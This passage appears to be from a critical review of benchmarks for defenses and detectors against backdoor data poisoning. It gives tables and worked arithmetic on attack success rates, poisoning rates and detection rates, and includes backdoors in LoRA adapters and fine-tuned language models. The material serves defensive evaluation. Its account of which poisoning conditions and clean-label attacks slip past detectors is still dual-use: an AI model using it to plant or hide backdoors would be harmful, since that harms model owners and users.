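| Blended | 100 | 59 | 88 |
| WaNet | 78 | 43 | 54 |
| AdvDoor | 4 | 99 | 0 |
| Narcissus | 0 | 69 | 1 |

AdvDoor and Narcissus fail on both MNIST and ImageNet-1K, so CIFAR-100 is the only dataset on which all five attacks work. If Narcissus has a 1% success rate on ImageNet-1K after a defense is applied, the defense deserves no credit, because the attack fails there without it. Abad and colleagues therefore leave such cases out of some of their comparisons, so their ImageNet-1K results provide no evidence about clean-label attacks.

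Attack success also varies between networks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-100, Blended succeeds 99% of the time against the transformer but only 37% to 51% of the time against the convolutional networks. WaNet succeeds 34% of the time against VGG-19. A defense that left WaNet at 30% on VGG-19 would have lowered its success rate by only 4 percentage points, though 30% would be a large improvement against BadNets.

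### Reversals between networks, datasets and poisoning rates

The next table gives the CIFAR-100 results in percent, averaged over networks and attacks. Incompatibility Clustering, in the last row, is a filter that splits the training data into groups such that training on one group does not help a network learn the others. The owner can then discard the suspicious groups.

| Defense | Clean accuracy, no poisons | Clean accuracy, 20% poisoned | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
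|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 68.3 | 62.1 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 |
| PDB | 71.6 | 60.5 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | 48.4 | 26.7 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.5 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 38.2 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 26.2 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 22.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1 | 46.5 | 41.4 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Incompatibility Clustering | 69.2 | 63.9 | 55.9 | 65.7 | 80.0 | 95.1 |

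Without a defense, the attacks succeed about 74% of the time on average, and the networks reach about 80% clean accuracy on unpoisoned data. NAD and PDB best balance stopping attacks with preserving accuracy, but when the training data is clean, NAD lowers accuracy by about 12 points and PDB by about 8. Attacks succeed less often against these two defenses at poisoning rates of 5% and 20% than at the two lowest rates, which may be partly due to the absence of Narcissus at the higher rates.

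Trap and Replace stopped far more backdoor attacks on DenseNet-121 than on ViT-B/16. It cut the average attack success rate from 75% to about 7% on DenseNet-121, with 63% clean accuracy, but only from 77% to about 51% on ViT-B/16. The two networks were about equally vulnerable without a defense, so the difference comes from how the defense works on each.

Abad and colleagues attribute the gap to tuning for convolutional networks. Pretraining is another possible cause. The transformer reached 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, at least 12 points higher than any convolutional network. A transformer of that size is unlikely to do so well when trained from scratch on 50,000 small images, so it probably started from pretrained weights. If the convolutional networks did not, the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of pretraining.

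Metasift failed on CIFAR-100 but worked on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100, it reduced clean accuracy to about 12%, even with no poisons in the data, and at a 20% poisoning rate the attacks still succeeded 68% of the time. On ImageNet-1K, it was the only defense that worked. It kept clean accuracy at about 71%, roughly the same as without a defense, and held the average attack success rate to 1.4% or less at every poisoning rate. Without a defense, BadNets, Blended and WaNet succeed 54% to 88% of the time on ImageNet-1K, so the low success rate is due to Metasift and not to weak attacks. The study does not explain why the results differ between datasets, but the subset Metasift keeps from CIFAR-100 may be too small to train on.

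The two filters at the bottom of the table get worse as the poisoning rate rises. A filter that catches 90% of the poisons misses 25 when the attacker has poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-100's 50,000 images, but 1,000 at a rate of 20%. Hundreds of mislabelled images are more than enough to plant a backdoor. At a rate of 5%, attacks still succeed about 80% of the time against both filters, and at 20% the filters provide almost no protection. They look attractive in a paper that emphasizes clean performance, and Incompatibility Clustering loses only about 5 points of clean accuracy between the lowest and highest poisoning rates.

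### Attack success rates of broken models

Most of the other defenses failed on ImageNet-1K. PDB, Incompatibility Clustering and AIBD did not finish within 10 hours. NAD finished but left networks with 0.1% clean accuracy, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

NAD's average attack success rate on ImageNet-1K is 50% at most of the poisoning rates, including zero, where there is no backdoor. The likely reason is that the defense breaks the network, which then gives every image the same label. The measured success rate is 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% otherwise. The other averages for NAD and for Reback, a similarly broken defense, fit this explanation, since 42.9%, 57.1% and 62.5% equal three runs in seven, four in seven and five in eight. These figures are therefore not evidence about backdoors.

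On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU's attack success rate was at most 4.4%, but its clean accuracy was only 1% to 2%. Reporting the attack success rate alone would make the defense look excellent.

### Repeated runs and a score for consistency

Abad and colleagues also repeated one setting ten times, using BadNets, a ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 and a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. They show the spread only in a plot. Since most combinations in the main experiments were probably run only once, small differences between two defenses at a low poisoning rate may be due to chance. The collapse of Metasift and the failure of the filters are much too large and consistent to be due to chance.

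Some of this variation probably comes from the attack. Attackers usually pick the images to poison at random, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, often saw large fluctuations when they repeated attacks. They also found that the method of choosing images made a clear difference at a 1% poisoning rate but little at 10%. The ten repeated runs used a 0.5% rate, where random selection should matter even more.

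To measure how well a defense carries over to new data, Abad and colleagues propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For defense $d$ and experiment $e$ (one network, attack and poisoning rate), let $\mu_{d,e}$ be the average attack success rate over the datasets $D_1,\dots,D_{|D|}$. The score is the average distance from that mean:

$$\text{MADS}_d=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\big|\text{ASR}^{D_i}_{d,e}-\mu_{d,e}\big| .$$

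If a defense leaves success rates of 10%, 30% and 80% on three datasets, the mean is 40%. The distances from the mean are 30, 10 and 40 points, and the score is their average, about 27 points. Lower scores mean more consistent results.

A defense that left every attack at 90% success on all three datasets would get the best possible score, zero, so a low score does not show that a defense works. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the three lowest scores, but on ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace reduced average clean accuracy to about 14%, I-BAU destroyed the model and PDB did not finish.

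The score also reflects differences unrelated to the defense. Without a defense, Narcissus succeeds about 0%, 69% and 1% of the time on the three datasets, so using no defense against it would score about 30 points. Subtracting the undefended success rate first would make the score more useful.

### Default settings

The main weakness of the experiments is that Abad and colleagues ran each defense with the settings in its published code, without tuning. Most designers chose those settings by experiment, often on CIFAR-10, so a failure on ImageNet-1K may be due to a poor learning rate rather than a flaw in the method. Abad and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated several defenses, but argue that default settings are the only fair and realistic choice.

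Their argument is strong for the attack success rate. A researcher who tunes a defense on this rate uses information that the owner of a real model lacks, because the owner does not know the trigger and so cannot measure how often the attack works.

Any owner with a clean test set can measure clean accuracy. An owner who saw it fall to 0.1% would lower the learning rate, shorten the repair or give up on the defense. The accuracy collapses on ImageNet-1K therefore show that the published settings do not transfer, but they are weak evidence that the methods cannot work at that scale. Failures that an owner could not see are more worrying, such as a filter that keeps accuracy high but leaves the backdoor in place.

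Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defense on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate to test how sensitive the defenses were to tuning. Defenses that prune neurons depended heavily on the setting. With NAD, strong distillation badly reduced clean accuracy, and weak distillation did not stop the Blended attack. Changing I-BAU's setting had little effect. Poor tuning is therefore a more plausible explanation for NAD's failures than for I-BAU's, although results on CIFAR-10 can't show which settings I-BAU would need on ImageNet-1K.

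### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench is a public codebase and leaderboard for backdoor attacks and defenses. Since the first version appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, Wu and colleagues have added 12 attacks and 23 defenses, for totals of 20 and 32. The main evaluation in their 2024 paper uses 12 attacks and 16 defenses on four datasets and four networks, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Wu and colleagues report results for 11,492 combinations, while a complete grid would contain 15,360.

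They rank defenses by a score called the defense effectiveness rate (DER). For a defense that lowers the attack success rate by $a$ and clean accuracy by $c$, with a rise in either counted as zero, the score is

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\,(1+a-c).$$

A defense that changes nothing has a defense effectiveness rating (DER) of 0.5. Most defenses scored clearly lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three easier datasets, which agrees with what Abad and colleagues found on ImageNet-1K. But DER is too high for defenses that ruin a model whose accuracy was already modest. A ResNet on Tiny ImageNet starts at about 58% clean accuracy. If a defense reduced both that accuracy and a 100% attack success rate to zero, its DER would be $(1+1-0.58)/2=0.71$, well above 0.5.

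Wu and colleagues also found that poisoning more images can help the defender. With NAD and three other defenses that fine-tune on clean data, attack success first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. In the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues on CIFAR-10, for example, the poisoned network before any defense classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 92% at 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes the weights more when the network fits the clean images poorly, and that these larger changes erase the backdoor.

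The drop to 92% probably occurs because clean-label attacks can poison only images from the target class. On CIFAR-10, a 10% rate poisons that whole class, so the network misclassifies many clean images of it, as in Borgnia and colleagues' test with a fully patched class. An attacker who stayed at 5% would avoid this problem, so the result may reflect the clean-label limit more than the effect of high poisoning rates in general.

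ABL, a training-time defense that isolates the images a network learns fastest, failed completely at a 5% poisoning rate but succeeded completely at 10%. None of the 500 images it isolated were poisoned at the lower rate, and all of them were at the higher rate. Testing only one of these rates would have hidden how much the result depends on the poisoning rate.

The choice of network affects which defenses can be used. Three of the pruning defenses in the benchmark need information from a network's batch normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network. Standard vision transformers lack these layers, so the three defenses cannot be used on them, however they are tuned.

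In a larger independent comparison, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 methods for removing backdoors from finished models. They ran 122,236 experiments with eight attacks, three datasets, four networks and three poisoning rates. Most of the newer methods did not substantially outperform two early ones or give more consistent results. Dunnett and colleagues note that only four of the nine defenses in the 2022 version of BackdoorBench were designed to remove backdoors, so the benchmark's early results offered little evidence on whether newer removal methods work better.

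### HARVEY and four rival defenses

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, propose a training-time defense called HARVEY and compare it with four others on more than one network. Their method relies on the observation that networks usually learn a backdoor faster than the ordinary task. The steps are:

1. Train a network briefly on all the data and mark the half of the images with the lowest loss as suspicious.
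2. Train a new reference network on the suspicious images and make it unlearn the others, then use it to divide the data again. Twenty rounds of this produce a network that knows the backdoor well and little else.
3. Recover clean images that the last reference network wrongly marked as poisoned, using the reference network from the first round.
4. Train the final model on the images judged clean.

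The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the same six attacks. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for a clean-label attack that used a smaller budget. Without a defense, success rates were about 100%. The averages are recalculated from the paper's results for individual attacks, because its printed averages for ResNet-18 do not match those results.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, WRN16-1 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 |
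|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 5.5 | 11.9 | 17.0 |
| DBD | 39.3 | 68.8 | 100 |
| D-ST | 82.9 | 29.6 | 20.7 |
| CBD | 15.0 | 18.5 | 3.3 |
| HARVEY | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

D-ST is by far the worst defense on WRN16-1, a small residual network, while DBD is the worst on ResNet-18. Against BadNets, D-ST left an attack success rate of 99.97% on WRN16-1 and 0.01% on ResNet-18, with the same dataset and poisoning rate. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the failures on WRN16-1 to its small capacity. D-ST has to learn enough about ordinary images to recognize the clean ones, and a small network learns less.

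HARVEY's results are far more consistent. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested it on three other convolutional networks, where the attack success rate stayed at 2.15% or below, but they did not run the rival defenses on those networks or test any transformers. HARVEY usually lowered clean accuracy on the three networks by 1 to 3 percentage points, much less than NAD or PDB did in Abad and colleagues' experiments, though HARVEY's tests used CIFAR-10, which is an easier dataset than the CIFAR-100 used in those experiments.

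Zhao and Wressnegger tuned the defenses they compared with HARVEY unevenly. For CBD, they tried several training lengths and kept the one with the highest clean accuracy, which a real model owner could also do. For ABL, they tried six values of one setting and kept the one that gave the best defense, which would require knowing the attack. They kept the published settings for DBD and D-ST. HARVEY did better than ABL despite ABL's tuning advantage.

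HARVEY is fairly sensitive to its own settings. It uses a weight of 0.01 for the unlearning step, and at 0.015 or more either clean accuracy fell or the method stopped separating the images properly. An owner would notice the lost accuracy but not the surviving poisons. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested an adaptive attacker who fills the dataset with copies of one clean image to divert the defense from the poisons. The attack success rate stayed below 3%, and clean accuracy fell by up to about 5 points. They did not test an attacker who makes the poisons slower to learn, which would challenge the method's main assumption more directly.

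In the clean-label test on Tiny ImageNet, the attacker poisoned all 500 training images of one class, and HARVEY removed 99% of them, which left the final model about five images to learn that class from. Overall clean accuracy was 57.37%, almost the same as the undefended 57.43%, but one class in 200 can change this average by at most half a percentage point. Checking whether the model can still recognize the class would require measuring its accuracy on that class alone.

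## Detection rates and the conditions under which they were measured

Papers on detection methods often report a detection rate, the share of poisoned items that the method flags. This rate depends on the training setup as much as an attack success rate does. It also depends on whether the method looks for poisoned examples in a training set, backdoored models among trained ones, or inputs that contain a trigger while a model is in use. A 95% rate could mean 475 of 500 images, 19 of 20 models or 950 of 1,000 queries.

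A detection rate is also meaningless without the false-positive rate, the share of clean items that the method flags, because a method that flags every item detects 100% of the poisoned ones.

### Poisoned examples, backdoored models and triggered inputs

A detector of poisoned examples scores every training example and flags those beyond a threshold. The defender often gets the scores by training a model on the suspect data, so the result depends on the network and training recipe. Some methods also need a few examples that the defender knows are clean.

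The poisoning budget also needs careful reporting. *SCR* (2026), which compares a new detector with eight others, gives the poisoning rates of clean-label attacks for both the whole dataset and the target class. It counts a detection rate below 80% as a failure, though a detector at 80% still misses 100 of 500 poisons.

Detection rates can depend more on the attack than on anything else. *RPP* (2026) tested many detectors on ten attacks. The table shows four of them, with the percentage of poisons found and the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged.

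| Detector | BadNets: found | BadNets: wrongly flagged | Narcissus: found | Narcissus: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| Activation clustering | 97.8 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 26.7 |
| Confusion training | 93.9 | 8.7 | 22.1 | 17.5 |
| ASSET | 89.9 | 17.8 | 92.1 | 4.3 |

Against the clean-label attack Narcissus, activation clustering flagged clean images almost three times as often as poisoned ones. Deleting everything it flagged would therefore raise the share of poisons in the remaining data. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had reported the same weakness in *ASSET*, across 56 attack settings. The performance of most existing detectors varied greatly with the attack and the poisoning rate, and all of them failed on a strong clean-label backdoor.

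A backdoor detector examines a trained model and decides whether it contains a backdoor. Its detection rate depends on the models built for the test. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models on 14 architectures. All of its backdoors work well, so the rates do not cover weak ones. The thresholds for competing methods come from models kept out of the test, which is good practice, since choosing a threshold on the test models would make a method look better than it is. Most methods had to name the attacker's target class for a detection to count, but BARBIE only had to decide whether the model was backdoored, which is easier.

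*SpecGuard* (2026) detects triggered inputs while the model is running. It uses a common method of speeding up language models, in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the large model writes something the draft model did not predict, and the acceptance rate falls. The detector missed only 0.0% to 0.3% of triggered queries in the main experiments, but the triggers in those experiments almost always activated the backdoor. If a trigger works only some of the time, the model behaves normally on the other triggered queries and the detector misses them.

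The draft model is the clean reference, and a draft model with the same backdoor would agree with the malicious output. The false alarms come mostly from clean queries with short answers, so the false-positive rate would depend on the kinds of questions users ask.

### What a 95% detection rate leaves behind

Take a training set of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and a detector that flags 95% of the poisons and 5% of the clean images. It finds 475 poisons and misses 25. It also flags 5% of 49,500 clean images, which is 2,475. The same detector performs as follows when the attacker plants only 50 poisons:

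| Poisons planted | Poisons found | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poisoned | Poisons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 2,475 | 16% | 25 |
| 50 | about 48 | about 2,498 | 2% | 2 or 3 |

Someone reviewing the flagged images by hand would look at about six per poison in the first case and more than fifty in the second. Deleting them all would remove 5% of the clean data, which usually lowers accuracy only slightly if the losses are spread over all the classes. If the deleted clean images all came from one CIFAR-10 class, that class would lose half its images.

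Whether the 25 remaining poisons matter depends on how the attack's success changes with the number of poisons. The Checkerboard backdoor needs 20 poisons on CIFAR-10, so an attack with 500 would probably still work after a detector removed 475. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in language models worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, so a detector that removed 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped it. Both estimates assume that the surviving poisons are as strong as the rest, but a detector tends to miss the ones that look most like clean data, and those may be stronger or weaker.

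### Ten poisoned models per setting

Abad and colleagues tested three detectors of backdoored models alongside the removal defenses. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a planted trigger. Unicorn extends this search to triggers that are not patches, and BAN adds noise to the network's neurons to expose a backdoor.

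Each detection method was tested on ten poisoned models per setting and scored by how many it identified. The detectors caught BadNets and AdvDoor on several architectures when those attacks worked, but they missed Narcissus on CIFAR-100, where that attack usually works. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks, and most defense papers use ResNets.

Ten models are too few to say much about a rate. If a detector catches each backdoored model with probability $p$, independently, it catches all ten with probability $p^{10}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

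$$p=0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.74 .$$

A detector that misses about one in four backdoored models would still get a perfect score about once in twenty tries, so a small advantage on ResNet-18 may be chance. Abad and colleagues describe testing only poisoned models, so the experiment also gives no false-positive rate.

On MNIST, Narcissus and AdvDoor went mostly undetected for a different reason, because both attacks fail there even without a defense. The models learned almost no backdoor from the poisons, so a detector that calls these models clean is arguably right. Abad and colleagues make this point in a footnote. Averaging these results with the CIFAR-100 ones would mix harmless misses with dangerous ones.

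*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows the same effect on a gradual scale. Its detector tests LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task. It puts 21 different phrases in front of prompts and measures how often each one triggers the attacker's behaviour. An adapter trained with 5 poisons had a highest rate for any phrase of 2%, the same as a clean adapter, because the backdoor had not formed. The highest rate was 28% with 15 poisons, 53% with 20 and 100% with 25.

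The 21 phrases included the real trigger, which a defender would not know. With 15 or 20 poisons, only one phrase stood out, presumably the trigger, so a defender who did not test it might have missed both backdoors. With 25 or more, several other phrases stood out too.

### Thresholds that depend on the training recipe

The false-positive rate of a model detector depends on which clean models set the threshold. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a language model's weights. Its false-positive rate was originally measured on clean models that all shared one training recipe. Among clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. After the weight changes were rescaled to a standard size, the detector flagged none of six clean models and still caught all 50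 backdoored ones in that run.

Zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 39%, by the same calculation as before. The margin between backdoored models and the threshold was also smaller on other model families. Backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2, the family used to develop the method, but 1.3 to 4.5 times the threshold on Qwen, where the threshold is based on one clean model.

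The mix of clean and backdoored models can also make a result look better. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests image classifiers built on CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions. It judged 47 of 50 models correctly (94%), but 40 of the 50 were backdoored, so always answering "backdoored" would have scored 80%. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the three errors were missed backdoors and how many were false alarms. Three missed backdoors would be 7.5% of the backdoored models, while three false alarms would be 30% of the clean ones.

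In that comparison, Neural Cleanse also had an AUROC of 0.495. AUROC is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Neural Cleanse can find simple patch backdoors in ordinary classifiers, but it did not work on these models.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research program, states that detectors that reconstruct triggers gave acceptable results in more than half of the program's test rounds. They worked less well when several triggers led to the same label or when the trigger resembled ordinary patterns in the data.

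The poisoning rate also affects detection here, even though the detector never sees the training data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) used a low rate in its main tests to make detection hard, and every method scored low. Scores were considerably higher at a 10% rate, where MMBD, an existing detector, caught 98% of models with the WaNet backdoor and 78% of those with the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues. The original papers on the older detectors used much higher poisoning rates than those main tests and reported much higher detection rates.

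*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors that did well on a standard benchmark did worse on models trained with other hyperparameters.

### Activation gradients

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a poisoned-example detector called AGPD. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and calculates, for each image, the direction in which a layer's activations would have to change to raise the score of the image's label. These directions are similar within a clean class but spread out in the attacker's target class, because the network arrives at the same label in different ways for genuine and triggered images. AGPD flags classes with an unusual spread, then removes the images in them whose direction is far from that of a known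 clean image.

On CIFAR-10, AGPD found 96.7% of the poisoned images on average over twelve attacks and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images, or 5% for clean-label attacks, and gave the detectors ten clean images per class. They kept AGPD's two thresholds fixed and used one training recipe for each dataset. For CIFAR-10, this was 100 epochs of SGD at a learning rate of 0.01. They then varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 10%, the number of clean images, one of the thresholds, the architecture and the dataset, but not the learning rate or the number of epochs on any one dataset.

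Their tests of rival detectors show how much such conditions matter. The table gives the percentage of BadNets poisons found on CIFAR-10. In every column, 10% of the images were poisoned. PreAct-ResNet18 is a ResNet-18 with its normalization steps in a different order.

| Detector | One target class, PreAct-ResNet18 | Five target classes, PreAct-ResNet18 | One target class, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
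| Activation clustering | 0 | 97.5 | 0 |
| SCAn | 96.0 | 0 | 68.9 |
| ASSET | 3.2 | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| AGPD | 90.1 | 98.5 | 99.7 |

Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. With one target class, 5,000 poisons join at most 5,000 genuine images, so the poisons are no longer the smaller group. With five target classes, about 1,000 poisons join each class, and the method works. Published detection rates for activation clustering on BadNets therefore range from 0% here to 97.8% in *RPP*. SCAn fails with five target classes, probably because it looks for a class that differs from the others, and no class stands out when half are poisoned.

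ASSET's results depend on a small architectural detail. When Yuan and colleagues replaced PreAct-ResNet18 with the ordinary ResNet-18 that ASSET's designers recommend, its detection rate for BadNets rose from 3.2% to 90.7%, and its false-positive rate fell from 47.7% to 0.2%. On one adaptive attack, however, the same change lowered the detection rate from 97.2% to 54.6%. A defender can choose the network, so ASSET's designers may fairly recommend one, but comparing detectors on a single network would miss how much the results depend on that choice.

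AGPD was much steadier, but even a low false positive rate could remove much of one class's clean data. On VGG19, it wrongly flagged 6.9% of the clean images in the BadNets test, about 3,100 of 45,000. AGPD removes images only from classes it identifies as poisoned. If all 3,100 came from the attacker's target class, that class would lose about 60% of its clean images.

For every attack, the paper lists the same clean accuracy and attack success, to two decimals, for VGG19 and PreAct-ResNet18. Two architectures would not produce identical figures, so the numbers were probably copied from one table to the other. Readers therefore cannot tell how well the attacks worked on VGG19.

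### SAGE

Han and colleagues give the defender a few examples of poison as well as clean images. On CIFAR-10, their detector, SAGE, uses 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. It never trains on the suspect data. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns each image $i$ into a feature vector $z_i$, and SAGE estimates the probability that the image is poisoned as

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}\exp\big(\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}\exp\big(\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)} .$$

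Here $G$ is the set of verified images, $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and sim is cosine similarity. The constant $\tau$ controls how much the most similar images dominate the average. SAGE removes an image when $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5.

This detection rate depends on whether CIFAR-100 features suit the data and on which images the defender has verified. The victim model's architecture can't affect it, because the scoring doesn't use that model.

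SAGE found 480 to 500 of 500 poisons when tested against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 35% to 51%, which is the share of removed images that were clean, whereas most papers use the share of clean images that were removed. In the worst case, SAGE removed 506 clean images, which is 51% of the removed images but only 1% of the clean ones. By Han and colleagues' definition, the 5% false-positive rate in the example of 500 poisons would be 84%.

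SAGE did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%, and Han and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if most of its poisons are present. The drop was from six successes to two in 20 trials, which could be due to chance.

Han and colleagues varied the attack, the perturbation bound and the verified set, but always planted 500 poisons in CIFAR-10. SAGE's results depended heavily on the verified set. When the set included clean images from every class, SAGE could find most of the other poisons with two verified ones, and it wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images. When the clean images were chosen at random, it needed about five verified poisons and wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. The 180 to 220 range does not match the paper's main results, which show about 350 to 500 clean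 images removed in what appear to be the same settings.

Getting two confirmed poisons may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. If 1% of the data is poisoned and an inspector catches 14% of the poisons, the inspector would have to check about 1,400 randomly chosen images to find two. Han and colleagues assume a slower, more careful forensic check, which would need fewer images but more time per image. They have not tested what happens when the clean part of the verified set contains a poison, or when the attacker designs the poisons to evade SAGE.

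The results for gradient matching also raise doubts about how much of the protection comes from detection. The table covers victim models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 20 trials and a perturbation bound of 16.

| Defense | Images removed | Poisons found, of 500 | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95 | 94.9 |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5 | 89.9 |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10 | 90.1 |
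| Metasift | 1,000 | 51 | 40 | 89.5 |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5 | 87.9 |

EPIC found fewer poisons than the roughly 200 that would have been found by removing the same number of images at random, yet the attack almost always failed. Deep k-NN left 461 poisons in the data and still cut the attack's success rate to 10%.

Deep k-NN removed fewer than one image in 200, which should hardly affect a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but accuracy fell by almost 5 points. This suggests that the defended victims may have been trained differently from the undefended ones, which could itself have weakened the attack. The drop in attack success from 95% to 5% depends on the victim's training, unlike SAGE's count of 480 poisons. Training a victim on the unfiltered data with exactly the defended recipe would show how much of that drop SAGE caused.
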